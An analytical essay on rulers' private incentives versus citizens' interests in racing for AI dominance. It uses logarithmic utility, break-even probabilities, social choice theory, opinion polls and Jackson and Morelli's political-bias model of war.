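# Rulers' private gains from AI dominance and citizens' interest in a guaranteed share

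## Why might abundance make a country prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on dominance?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could make the world far richer. It could also put one state so far ahead that it can dictate terms to the others, a position known as AI dominance. The US government, at least, openly wants that position. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes its policy, which is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The alternative is a settlement, an agreement under which each side gets a guaranteed share of the new wealth and none seeks dominance.

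One argument holds that the richer AI makes everyone, the more sensible it becomes for a country to take a guaranteed share rather than gamble on dominance. That argument is about countries, but rulers decide whether a country races, and they may gain or lose things that their citizens never will.

### Diminishing marginal utility and risk aversion

The argument rests on diminishing marginal utility, an old idea in economics. It means that each further unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before, where utility measures how much good something does the person who has it. Economists call a utility function with this property concave because its graph flattens as wealth rises.

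The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, in English 1954), introduced the idea with a lottery ticket that has equal chances of paying nothing or 20,000 ducats, an average of 10,000. He thought that a very poor man who came by the ticket would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. Selling makes sense for the poor man because he needs the first few thousand ducats much more than the rest.

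Risk aversion, the preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average payoff, follows directly. Bernoulli imagined two players with 100 ducats each, who both stake 50 on a fair toss, so each will end with 50 or 150. By his formula, that gamble is worth the same as a sure amount equal to the square root of 50 × 150, or just under 87 ducats, so each player loses the equivalent of more than 13 ducats by agreeing to a fair game. A player who starts with 200 ducats and makes the same bet loses the equivalent of only about 6.

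The formula follows from the assumption that the utility of a small gain in wealth is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has. Adding up these gains as wealth goes from a to x gives a total gain in utility of ln(x/a), where ln is the natural logarithm. Staying at today's wealth scores 0, and any doubling adds 0.69, whatever the starting wealth.

Economists can check how well the logarithm fits real people by measuring elasticity, the percentage by which the value of an extra pound falls when income rises by 1%. Logarithmic utility has an elasticity of exactly 1. The Green Book, the British government's guide to appraising public projects, uses the same figure, according to CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* (2026). In *The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting*, Acland and Greenberg (2023) pooled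 1,711 American and British estimates and estimated an elasticity of 1.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.18 to 2.05.

Studies of risk-taking give a similar range. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, gathered 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. After correcting for journals' preference for striking results, they found a mean relative risk aversion of 1 in economics and of 2 to 7 in finance. The logarithm is therefore a fairly cautious choice, and people may well be more risk-averse than it implies. These estimates come from ordinary incomes, though, and nobody has observed how people value a thousandfold gain. It is also unclear whether a whole country can have such a curve.

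### Drexler's argument

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, applied the logarithm to the wealth that AI might create, in a 2018 talk called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* and a 2024 essay of the same title. "Paretotopian" is Drexler's word for futures in which almost everyone is better off than today and almost no one is worse off.

Drexler starts with two parties who each hold half of a fixed stock of resources, so one can gain only if the other loses. If the stock grows by half, which is a lot by the standards of ordinary planning, both can gain, but a greedy party can still do serious harm. If it takes 90% of the larger stock, the other party's holding falls from 0.5 to 0.15 of the original total. If the stock grows a thousandfold, both parties become vastly richer even when one takes 90%, because the other still gets 100 times the original total, or 200 times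 what it started with.

The greedy party's own gain matters more to a state tempted by dominance. In the talk, Drexler claims that taking everything gives a party not much more utility than having a reasonable share. Trying to take everything also provokes resistance, which puts the reasonable share at risk. Drexler argues that grabbing has negative value once a party accounts for that risk, and that it does best to aim for a division the others find roughly fair.

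Logarithmic utility alone does not establish this conclusion, because moving from 50% of the total to 90% adds ln 1.8, or 0.59, whether or not the total has grown. But after a thousandfold expansion, that 0.59 comes on top of the 6.91 that a country gains even with a half share.

Drexler's essay addresses a related difficulty in a footnote. Someone who now lives on $100,000 a year would care far more about a rise to $200,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million, although both are doublings and count equally on a logarithmic scale. Drexler infers that the value of an outcome depends on the chooser's position at the time of the choice. The argument therefore requires a further condition, which Drexler calls important, that decision-makers face the whole expansion as, in effect, a single choice. A government that looks only one doubling ahead sees a much more ordinary contest.

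### A worked example

Neither the talk nor the essay calculates how good a state's odds must be before a gamble makes sense. The figures below are illustrative and are not Drexler's.

In a simple example, two states each hold 1 unit of resources, and AI raises the total from 2 units to 2,000. Under a settlement, each state gets 1,000 units. If a state gambles on dominance instead, the winner takes all the gains and the loser still has 1 unit.

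| Outcome | Resources | Logarithmic utility, measured from today |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 1,000 | ln 1000 = 6.91 |
| Gamble, won | 2,000 | ln 2000 = 7.60 |
| Gamble, lost | 1 | ln 1 = 0 |

(Strictly, the winner has 1,999 units, since the loser keeps 1. At two decimal places this makes no difference.)

The break-even probability, p, is the chance of winning at which the gamble is as good as the settlement. With logarithmic utility, p × 7.60 + (1 − p) × 0 = 6.91, so p is about 0.91, and a state should refuse the gamble if its chance of winning is lower than that. With linear utility, where every unit counts the same, p is 0.50, so any edge over the rival justifies the gamble.

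Smaller growth makes for a bolder state:

| Growth in total resources | Break-even probability, logarithmic | Break-even probability, linear |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 4 times | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 10 times | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 100 times | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 times | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The table includes a fourfold expansion because a thousandfold one is a large assumption. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, by the research organisation RAND, estimates that an economy with autonomous AI agents would be nearly four times larger by 2045 than one that limits AI to the role of a tool. If that were the whole gain, a threshold of 0.71 would be more accurate. A higher elasticity would raise the threshold. With thousandfold growth, it reaches 0.995 at Acland and Greenberg's elasticity of 1.61, and 0.95 even at the bottom of their range.

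The loser's fate matters at least as much as the growth. Suppose the winner takes 90% and the loser gets 10%, perhaps through trade or by copying the technology. The break-even probability drops to 0.73, whether the total grows tenfold or a millionfold. Abundance makes a state cautious only to the extent that losing means missing out on it. If defeat means ruin, no odds short of certainty are good enough, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. For this reason, Bernoulli thought that anyone who stakes an entire fortune is a simpleton.

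A contest for AI dominance between nuclear powers may end in neither total victory nor total ruin. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people, would provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence against nuclear attack. He concludes that even a state with an enormous lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. This limit makes winning less valuable, which favours settling for a guaranteed share, but it also makes losing less harmful, which favours the gamble.

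The example treats the contest as free of cost. Including the cost strengthens Drexler's argument, because if the struggle destroys half of the new wealth, the winner ends up with the same 1,000 units that the settlement offered without a fight. The example also assumes that the settlement will hold, and dropping that assumption weakens the argument, because a state that doubts its rival's word cannot treat the settlement as a sure 6.91. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which both sides want the agreement but one cannot rely on the other to keep it later. The example also ignores the chance that the AI escapes control and destroys both winner and loser.

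### Status, security and power over others

So far the two states care only about how much they have. Drexler recognises that people also want things that growth does not multiply. Positional goods, such as rank and prestige, are valuable because others have less of them. The essay holds that abundance eases competition for them "to some degree", since large gaps in wealth become compatible with a high standard of living for all. (In the talk's version, the billionaires build starships and the global poor have to make do with orbital spacecraft.)

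Drexler asserts that states with very unequal resources could still be safe from one another, but he leaves the demonstration for elsewhere and calls for more work on the question. He offers no remedy for the wish for power over other people, which he says "remains problematic". These may be side issues for his purposes, but they are close to the main issue in a study of dominance, because a state that can dictate terms has, by definition, power over others.

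*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an arms race in which a state's security utility is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive number that measures the rivalry. In the example of the two states above, with capability in place of resources, the settlement leaves both with 1,000, and the gamble leaves one with 1,999 and the other with 1. Under this formula, the break-even probability is exactly 0.50, for any ψ and any amount of growth. Abundance no longer makes the states more cautious, because a lead over a rival does not lose value as both sides get richer.

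Real states presumably care about both wealth and standing, so their thresholds would lie between 0.50 and 0.91, depending on whose concern for standing counts.

### One utility function per country

Drexler recognizes that people within a country want different things. In the talk, he asks for policies that the US military and the Chinese Communist Party could accept and that would also make the rural poor well off. But his arithmetic uses only one curve for each side, so a country's curve has to represent the farmer, the general and the president at once.

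In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts for others (the agent) has interests of their own, and the others (the principals) cannot fully watch or direct what the agent does. The textbook case is a manager who runs a company on behalf of its shareholders. In a state, the citizens are the principals and the ruler is the agent. "Ruler" here means the person or small group who decides what the state does, in any type of regime. A leader who would benefit from a war without bearing its burdens may choose a war that the country would refuse. In models of war, this mismatch is called political bias. The same problem can arise in a race for AI dominance, and it may be worse there because a leader might use the winning technology to secure power at home.

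A ruler could prefer the gamble without being reckless by temperament. Bernoulli mentions a rich prisoner who owns 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. The second 2,000 may be worth more to him than to someone poorer, even though extra money is generally worth less to people who already have more. Bernoulli set such cases aside as exceedingly rare, but they may be less rare among rulers. A leader who expects prison or exile on losing office already has all the consumption anyone could want, and a settlement that makes the country a thousand times richer may still not provide the one thing this leader lacks, which is safety from that fate.

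Recent formal models of an AI race leave out rulers whose payoffs differ from their citizens'. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first receives A, the other receives B, and if either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c. Let x be the chance, below one half, that a country at the baseline pace comes first against a rival that accelerates. If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. The two are then in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race although both would prefer mutual restraint. If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is less than c, mutual restraint is also stable, provided that each country expects it of the other. The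 report's list of limitations includes countries with unequal payoffs, countries with different perceptions and private firms as extra players, but it does not mention that A might differ between a ruler and the citizens.

Other models also give each competitor a single payoff. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the leader of the race receives the expected economic value of AGI minus the investment and the expected cost of a catastrophe. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the United States and China as the two players and finds that in a one-shot game they sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring both the most growth. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also assign one expected utility to each state. Under the heading "Nested games", however, they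 note that a ruling party plays to keep executive power, and that its short-term choices may contradict what is rational for the nation in the long term. They leave the matter to future work.

As an invented example, suppose that x is 0.3 and the shared cost c is 1 in Abraham and colleagues' formula. Suppose also that coming first rather than second is worth 2 to citizens and 10 to their ruler, who would gain standing and security in office. For citizens, the left-hand side is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is less than the cost, so mutual restraint can hold. For the ruler, it is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is more than the cost, so the ruler accelerates.

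## Can a country have an attitude to risk?

A ruler can be bolder than the country only if the country has an attitude to risk. A person can be cautious or bold, but it is less obvious that hundreds of millions of people can be so collectively, because they differ in what they own, want and expect to happen.

### When citizens add up to one cautious person

The sum is easy if every citizen has logarithmic utility and holds a fixed fraction f of national wealth Y, whatever happens to Y. Each citizen's utility is then ln(fY), which equals ln f + ln Y. Adding this up over n citizens gives n ln Y plus a constant. The constant reflects how unequal the country is, but it is the same in every outcome, so it doesn't affect comparisons between outcomes. The country therefore has the same attitude to risk as one person with logarithmic utility. The break-even probability for a thousandfold expansion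 is 0.91 for the billionaire and the cleaner alike, so combining their views requires no theory.

Citizens with different elasticities do disagree, because those with a higher elasticity hold out for better odds.

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known rule for combining such people's preferences. He assumed that each citizen maximises expected utility and that whoever chooses for society does too. He also assumed the Pareto principle, which here means that if every citizen finds two options equally good, so does whoever chooses for society. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of the citizens' utilities.

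Each outcome can be written as a list of numbers, one for each citizen's utility. By the Pareto principle, two options with the same list are equally good for society, so only the list matters. Because society maximises expected utility, a fifty-fifty gamble between two lists must have a value exactly halfway between theirs. Only a weighted sum of the citizens' utilities, plus or minus a constant, has that property. Cautious citizens have concave utility functions, and a sum of concave functions is concave, so if their shares are fixed, the country is cautious too.

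The theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same odds, as gamblers at a roulette wheel do. It also doesn't determine how much weight each citizen gets. Multiplying one citizen's utility function by ten changes none of that citizen's choices, but it makes the citizen count ten times as much in the sum. Harsanyi argued for equal weights. The essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* explains that he imagined an impartial person with an equal chance of being anyone in society, who would maximise average utility. Equal weighting requires comparing utility between people. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) recounts how economists and philosophers have argued ever since about its ethical meaning and its treatment of inequality.

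Robert Wilson's 1968 paper *The Theory of Syndicates* studies groups that make one risky decision and divide the proceeds, such as investors who drill an oil well together. Wilson showed that such a group acts as if it were one person if its members hold the same beliefs and share the risk efficiently, so that no two of them could both gain by trading part of what they get in one outcome for part of what they get in another.

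If citizens share wealth efficiently and it grows a great deal, most of it goes to the bolder citizens, and the group as a whole becomes less cautious. Suppose a bold citizen with an elasticity of 1 and a cautious one with an elasticity of 2 would each get 1 unit from a total of 2. Efficiency requires the ratio of their marginal utilities to be the same in every outcome, so the bold citizen's holding must equal the square of the cautious one's. From a total of 2,000, the bold citizen gets about 1,956 units and the cautious one 44, and the pair's joint elasticity falls from 1.33 to 1.01. More generally, Hara and Kuzmics (2002) proved that when people share beliefs but differ in their attitudes to risk, then under fairly mild conditions the group's relative risk aversion falls as the total rises, from that of its most cautious member towards that of its boldest.

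So abundance could make a perfectly insured country almost as bold as its boldest citizens. If those citizens have logarithmic utility, the threshold stays near 0.91. But someone with an elasticity of 0.5 breaks even at 0.70, and a few such people could lower the country's threshold part of the way to that figure.

Even when a group shares risk efficiently, which gamble it should prefer may depend on who gets the proceeds. In *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, Pratt and Zeckhauser found that a group can always rank gambles before deciding how to divide the proceeds only if its members' utility functions belong to a particular family, which includes the logarithm. Wilson thought that when members' beliefs differ, a group could act as one person only under linear sharing rules, which give each member a fixed sum plus a fixed fraction of the total. In *The Theory of Syndicates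 and Linear Sharing Rules*, Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) showed that linear rules are sufficient but not necessary.

Countries have no contract of this kind. Taxes and pensions spread some risks, but nobody has agreed what a truck driver in Minnesota would receive if the United States won a race for AI dominance.

### Winners and losers inside the winning country

Without such an agreement, citizens' shares may change with the outcome. Suppose a country has 1 unit of wealth, split equally between two groups of the same size, owners and workers. Under a settlement, the country gets 1,000 units, still split equally. If it wins the race, it gets 2,000, of which the owners keep 1,900.

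| Outcome | Owners' wealth | Workers' wealth | Owners' utility gain | Workers' utility gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 500 | 500 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| Gamble, won | 1,900 | 100 | 8.24 | 5.30 |
| Gamble, lost | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The owners should gamble if their chance of winning is above 0.84. The workers should refuse at any odds, because even certain victory would leave them with a fifth of what the settlement offers. Average welfare is also lower after a win (6.77) than under the settlement (6.91). Summed welfare is therefore higher under the settlement than with certain victory, even though victory would double the national wealth.

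If the government divided the winnings equally, both groups would return to a threshold of 0.91. So the country's attitude to the gamble depends on what the government promises about redistribution and whether workers believe it. The gains that a small group can keep for itself determine how unequal the real division would be.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Citizens disagree about the facts as well as the stakes. In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults which country was more advanced in developing AI (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Thirty-six percent said China, 12% said the United States, 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. People who disagree this much about which country is ahead now are unlikely to agree on the odds of winning.

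The natural remedy is to combine everyone's probabilities into one set and everyone's values into another, then maximise expected utility. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) set two modest conditions for any such procedure. If all members hold the same belief, the group should hold it too, and the group should never choose an option when every member prefers another. They proved that a procedure can meet both conditions only if it takes the group's probabilities from one person alone.

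In an invented example with two citizens, racing leads either to dominance or to diffusion, in which the technology spreads and no state stays ahead. Both citizens score the settlement at 0.

| | Chance of dominance | Value of dominance | Value of diffusion | Expected value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +1 | −5 | +0.4 |
| B | 0.1 | −5 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Averaged beliefs and values | 0.5 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

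A could be a general who wants a lead and expects to get one. B could be an engineer who wants the technology to be open to all and thinks that nobody can hoard it for long. A's expected value from racing is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, and B's is the same with the outcomes swapped. Both want to race, yet a planner who averages their beliefs and their values gets −2 and decides against it. Using A's probabilities for both still gives −2, because each outcome is worth −2 on average. With A's probabilities, the planner would race only if A's values also had about 92% of the weight or more.

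The two citizens' agreement is not a good reason to side with them against the planner, because it is what theorists call spurious unanimity. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes this as a disagreement about tastes and a disagreement about beliefs cancelling each other out. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which supporters and opponents of an amendment both welcome a rule that requires a two-thirds majority, because each side believes it has more than two-thirds of the voters, though they cannot both be right. A and B are in the same position, because whatever happens, one of them will gain 1 and the other will lose 5.

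Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid the impossibility by requiring society to respect unanimity only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. Under that weaker principle, society's utility is again a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its belief is a weighted average of individual beliefs. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also requires the group to revise its beliefs correctly as evidence comes in. He concludes that the group must combine probabilities geometrically, by multiplying and rescaling them, while still adding values. For A and B, the probability is 0.5 under both methods, and the planner rejects the race. A country with divided beliefs can therefore have a consistent attitude to risk, but its planner must sometimes overrule every citizen.

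### Majorities that go round in circles

Voting avoids weighing one person's utility against another's, but it has a defect that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose three groups of equal size each rank three policies for their country: racing, agreeing a settlement with its rival, and pausing on its own.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalists | Racing | Settlement | Pause |
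| Internationalists | Settlement | Pause | Racing |
| Abstainers | Pause | Racing | Settlement |

The abstainers want no advanced AI. If their country is going to build it anyway, they would rather keep all the proceeds than share them with a rival they distrust.

Two groups out of three prefer racing to a settlement, two prefer a settlement to a pause, and two prefer a pause to racing. Whichever of these the government chooses, a majority would prefer another. If the options are voted on two at a time, the order of the votes decides the result. A leader who wants to race first puts the settlement against the pause. The settlement wins, then loses to racing. A leader who wants the settlement first puts racing against the pause. The pause wins, then loses to the settlement. Either leader can truthfully claim that a majority preferred the winning policy in the last vote.

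If everyone saw the policies as points on a line from pause to settlement to racing, and liked each one less the further it lay from their favourite, no cycle could arise, as the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948. The cycle here depends on the abstainers, who rank settlement last. A poll that records only first choices cannot show how common such people are.

### A shared aversion to ruin

These difficulties may be less serious in practice than on paper. A government can turn down a very bad gamble without a complete utility function for the country. If every citizen needs at least a 0.84 chance of winning to break even, and no informed person puts the chance above 0.70, then every citizen should refuse, whatever weights the planner uses and whichever informed estimate is right. If every group ranks racing last, only two policies remain, and a vote between two policies cannot cycle.

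The same idea rules out the agreement between A and B. A planner can test an option against every belief in a common set instead of choosing one set of odds. A's and B's values add up to −4 whether the race ends in dominance or diffusion, so no belief about the odds can justify the agreement for the pair.

If nearly everyone shares a rough aversion to ruin, that aversion can rule out some policies without any solution to the general problem of aggregation. But this reply works only when people agree about which policy risks ruin. Someone who thinks a rival's dominance would be ruin may see racing as the cautious choice, while someone equally averse to ruin who fears losing control of AI could want the opposite.

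### What people tell pollsters

Americans appear to have both fears, and their answers depend heavily on which one they are asked about. When pollsters ask about leadership alone, many people want it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey in which 2,000 Americans rated from 0 to 10 how important it was for their country to be the world leader in AI development and use. Of these, 72% gave at least a 6, including 37% who gave a 10. In Pew Research Center's survey a year later, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Neither question mentions a downside to leading, and the scales differ too much to show a trend.

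When a question does mention a downside to caution, most voters usually still choose caution. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules even if these might hand the lead in AI to China. Voters do care about the contest, since a majority in the firm's March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. In a Fox News poll reported in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), 8 in 10 registered voters chose careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 chose rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The word "careful" is easy to agree with, though, and may have drawn some voters to that option.

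A Politico poll in September 2026 found opinion more evenly divided. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but that they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. This suggests that fear of ruin may not settle the matter.

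The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 adults later that month. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% thought it too slow. The majority included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. People among the 64% may have different reasons for their view. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders worries mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He would not welcome a settlement that brought those trucks sooner, even if it removed all danger of war.

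There is less evidence from China. The best comparison is a December 2025 survey by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. It had 2,036 respondents in China, 2,012 in the United States and about 10,000 in five other countries. Lundgren and Tallberg asked them "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation", on a seven-point scale, and support was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Respondents then chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or firms were in charge, and whether regulation was national or international.

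Americans clearly favoured safety over innovation. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but by too little to rule out chance (p = 0.072). Support for international regulation, the feature closest to a settlement, was weakest in the two countries that would have to agree to one. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference, while people in the other five countries preferred international regulation. Across the whole sample, respondents with high incomes, high education and managerial or professional jobs, the groups rulers tend to come from, put less emphasis on safety than others did.

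A telephone poll of 1,002 adults in mainland China in spring 2025 covered dominance more directly, though not in AI. Respondents could choose for China to be the world's dominant leader, share leadership or not lead at all. Smeltz and Dong report in *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* that 48% chose shared leadership and 41% chose dominance. When Americans last answered a similar question about their own country, in 2023, 66% chose shared leadership and 22% chose dominance. Chinese respondents are also more hopeful about AI. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found that more than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, against less than 45% of Americans. The article warns that optimism and fear can look alike among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. People in an authoritarian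 state may also be guarded with a stranger who asks about national policy.

Respondents to these surveys did not choose between a guaranteed share and a gamble with stated odds, so their answers can't be used to estimate a break-even probability for either country. The answers do make it hard to argue that the American public is demanding a race whatever the consequences. Support for national dominance seems to be more common in China, but the evidence is too indirect to tell whether it extends to AI.

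### A usable meaning for the nation's interest

The nation's interest in an AI race can still be defined as the summed welfare of its citizens, calculated using the shares they would actually receive in each outcome and one set of odds for everybody. Some claims about that interest hold for any reasonable choice of weights and odds, such as the claim that it is served by refusing a gamble that would probably ruin most citizens. Other claims depend on contestable weights, and a ruler who decides such a case either way has not obviously wronged anyone.

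This meaning also separates a ruler's interests from the ruler's beliefs. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted a slowdown out of concern that China would gain an advantage. A leader can sincerely hold that view, rightly or wrongly, without gaining personally from the race. To find out whether private payoffs influence the decision, one has to keep the ruler's beliefs about the odds, replace the ruler's stakes with the citizens', and ask whether the ruler would still choose to race.

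## When does a ruler gain from a gamble that the country would refuse?

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, pointed out that because war is costly and risky, rational states should be able to find a settlement they all prefer to fighting. One reason they sometimes fail is that the person who decides has different stakes from the country. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, turned this idea into a model simple enough to work through by hand.

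### How political bias leads to war

Jackson and Morelli imagine two countries, i and j, with wealth w(i) and w(j). If either attacks, each country loses a fraction C of its wealth to the fighting, and the winner takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth. Country j wins with probability p. The ruler of j controls a share a of the country's existing wealth and would control a share a′ of anything j captured.

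For this ruler, attacking brings an expected gain of p·G·w(i)·a′. The expected loss is [C + (1 − p)G]·w(j)·a, because j pays for the fighting whatever happens but gives up the fraction G only if it loses. The ruler wants war if the gain is larger than the loss. Dividing both by a gives the condition:

B·p·G·w(i) > [C + (1 − p)G]·w(j)

Here B is the political bias, the ruler's share of the spoils (a′) divided by the ruler's share of the country's wealth (a). A ruler with a bias of 1 weighs gains and losses as the country does. A ruler who controls 1% of the country's wealth but would get 3% of the spoils has a bias of 3. So does one who controls 10% and would get 30%, because only the ratio matters.

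In Jackson and Morelli's example, both countries have wealth of 100, the odds are even, C is 0.1 and G is 0.4. The left-hand side is B × 0.5 × 0.4 × 100, or 20B. The right-hand side is (0.1 + 0.2) × 100, or 30. The ruler therefore attacks only if B is above 1.5.

The same condition gives a break-even probability for each level of bias. When the countries are equally wealthy, this probability is (1 + C/G)/(1 + B), or 1.25/(1 + B) in this example.

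| Political bias | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.31 |

The first row describes a ruler who is more cautious than the country. Jackson and Morelli suggest that bias may fall below 1 when a politician expects to lose office after a defeat, and so gives losses extra weight. A ruler with a bias of 0.5 would turn down a war with a four-in-five chance of victory, even though the citizens would gain from it on average.

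Bias can come from motives other than money. Jackson and Morelli mention personal recognition, power, easier re-election in wartime and generals' desire to keep their troops occupied. They admit that they treat all of these as if they were financial.

In their model, a ruler becomes less biased after a victory. Suppose the ruler who controls 1% of the country's wealth and gets 3% of the spoils wins the war in the example. The country then has 130 units, of which the ruler controls 2.1, or 1.6%. The ruler's bias falls from 3 to about 1.9 (3 divided by 1.6) in the next war. Repeated victories also leave the country so much richer than its neighbours that the spoils no longer cover the cost of fighting. Both effects build up over a series of wars, so they would come too late in a race for AI dominance if a single victory decided the race.

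### Why citizens might choose a hawk

If countries cannot pay each other to avoid a war, citizens want an unbiased ruler (one with a bias of 1), who will decide as they would. Payments change this preference if the country that receives one can be trusted not to attack afterwards. Two unbiased rulers will then always reach a deal, but a ruler who is known to be keen on war can demand a concession.

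In the example, war costs an unbiased country 10 on average, because the spoils it might win and the spoils it might lose cancel out. Its ruler will therefore pay up to 10 for peace. A ruler with bias B will accept no less than 20 − 30/B, which is nothing at a bias of 1.5, 5 at a bias of 2 and 10 at a bias of 3. If each country can choose a ruler with a bias of either 1 or 3, its citizens can expect the following wealth:

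| | Rival's ruler has bias 1 | Rival's ruler has bias 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Own ruler has bias 1 | 100 | 90 |
| Own ruler has bias 3 | 110 | 90 (war) |

Game theorists call this a Hawk-Dove game. Each country wants a hawkish ruler if the other has a dove, but two hawks fight. The two 90s are equal because a hawk with a bias of exactly 3 demands 10, which is what the war would cost the other country. If the hawk's bias is slightly lower, the demand is slightly under 10, and the other country does better by choosing a dove and paying. Jackson and Morelli therefore expect one country to have a hawkish ruler and the other not to.

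Choosing a hawk is more dangerous when citizens don't know how large the spoils will be. In a second example, G is either 0.4 or 0.6. A ruler with a bias of 3 collects 10 if G is 0.4. If G is 0.6, that ruler demands nearly 17, the rival still offers no more than 10, and the countries fight. A ruler with a bias of 2 collects 5 or 10, depending on G, and never fights. Here the citizens should choose the more hawkish ruler only if they are at least 80% sure that the spoils will be small. Voters choosing a leader for an AI race are much less certain than that about the spoils.

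*Political Bias and War* covers a single confrontation. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to a ruler who stays in office for a long time. In this version, a country that can choose its ruler always picks one biased towards war. If power is uneven, that ruler may take the country to war, sometimes after a long delay.

Abundance weakens the case for a hawk. In Jackson and Morelli's first example, a hawk brings the citizens 10 more than an ordinary peace would, or 10 less if war follows. The hawk is therefore worth choosing as long as the chance of war is below one half. In the earlier example of an AI race with logarithmic utility, a hawk who obtained 60% of the new wealth instead of 50% would raise the citizens' utility from 6.91 to 7.09. But if the hawk provoked a race that their country had an even chance of winning, their expected utility would fall to 3.80. They should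 choose the hawk only if the chance of provoking a race is below about 5.5%.

### Private payoffs in a race for AI dominance

Jackson and Morelli count every unit of wealth equally, so making both countries a thousand times richer would leave every threshold in their model unchanged. The model therefore cannot show whether a ruler's private stakes outweigh the caution that abundance creates. The logarithmic example can show this with a small extension that is not theirs.

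As before, the settlement is worth 6.91, victory 7.60 and defeat 0. Suppose that victory also brings the ruler a private payoff b, and that defeat brings a private loss L. Both are measured from the ruler's personal position under the settlement. The gamble is exactly as good as the settlement when p(7.60 + b) − (1 − p)L = 6.91, so the break-even probability is:

p = (6.91 + L)/(7.60 + b + L)

| Private payoff from winning (b) | Private loss from losing (L) | Break-even probability |
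|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 7 | 0.95 |

A ruler with no private stakes is as cautious as the citizens. A ruler who gains 7 from victory and loses nothing personally from defeat would gamble at slightly worse than even odds.

A private payoff of 7 is very large, however. On the logarithmic scale, it is worth as much as multiplying one's wealth by about 1,100. This ruler cares about personally winning as much as about everything that abundance would bring. How strong the private motive must be depends on the odds:

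| Chance of winning | Smallest b that justifies the gamble (L = 0) | Equivalent increase in the ruler's own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.03 | 2.8 times |
| 0.7 | 2.27 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 6.21 | 500 times |

A ruler needs an extraordinary private motive to race in an even contest, but a modest one may be enough if the country is well ahead.

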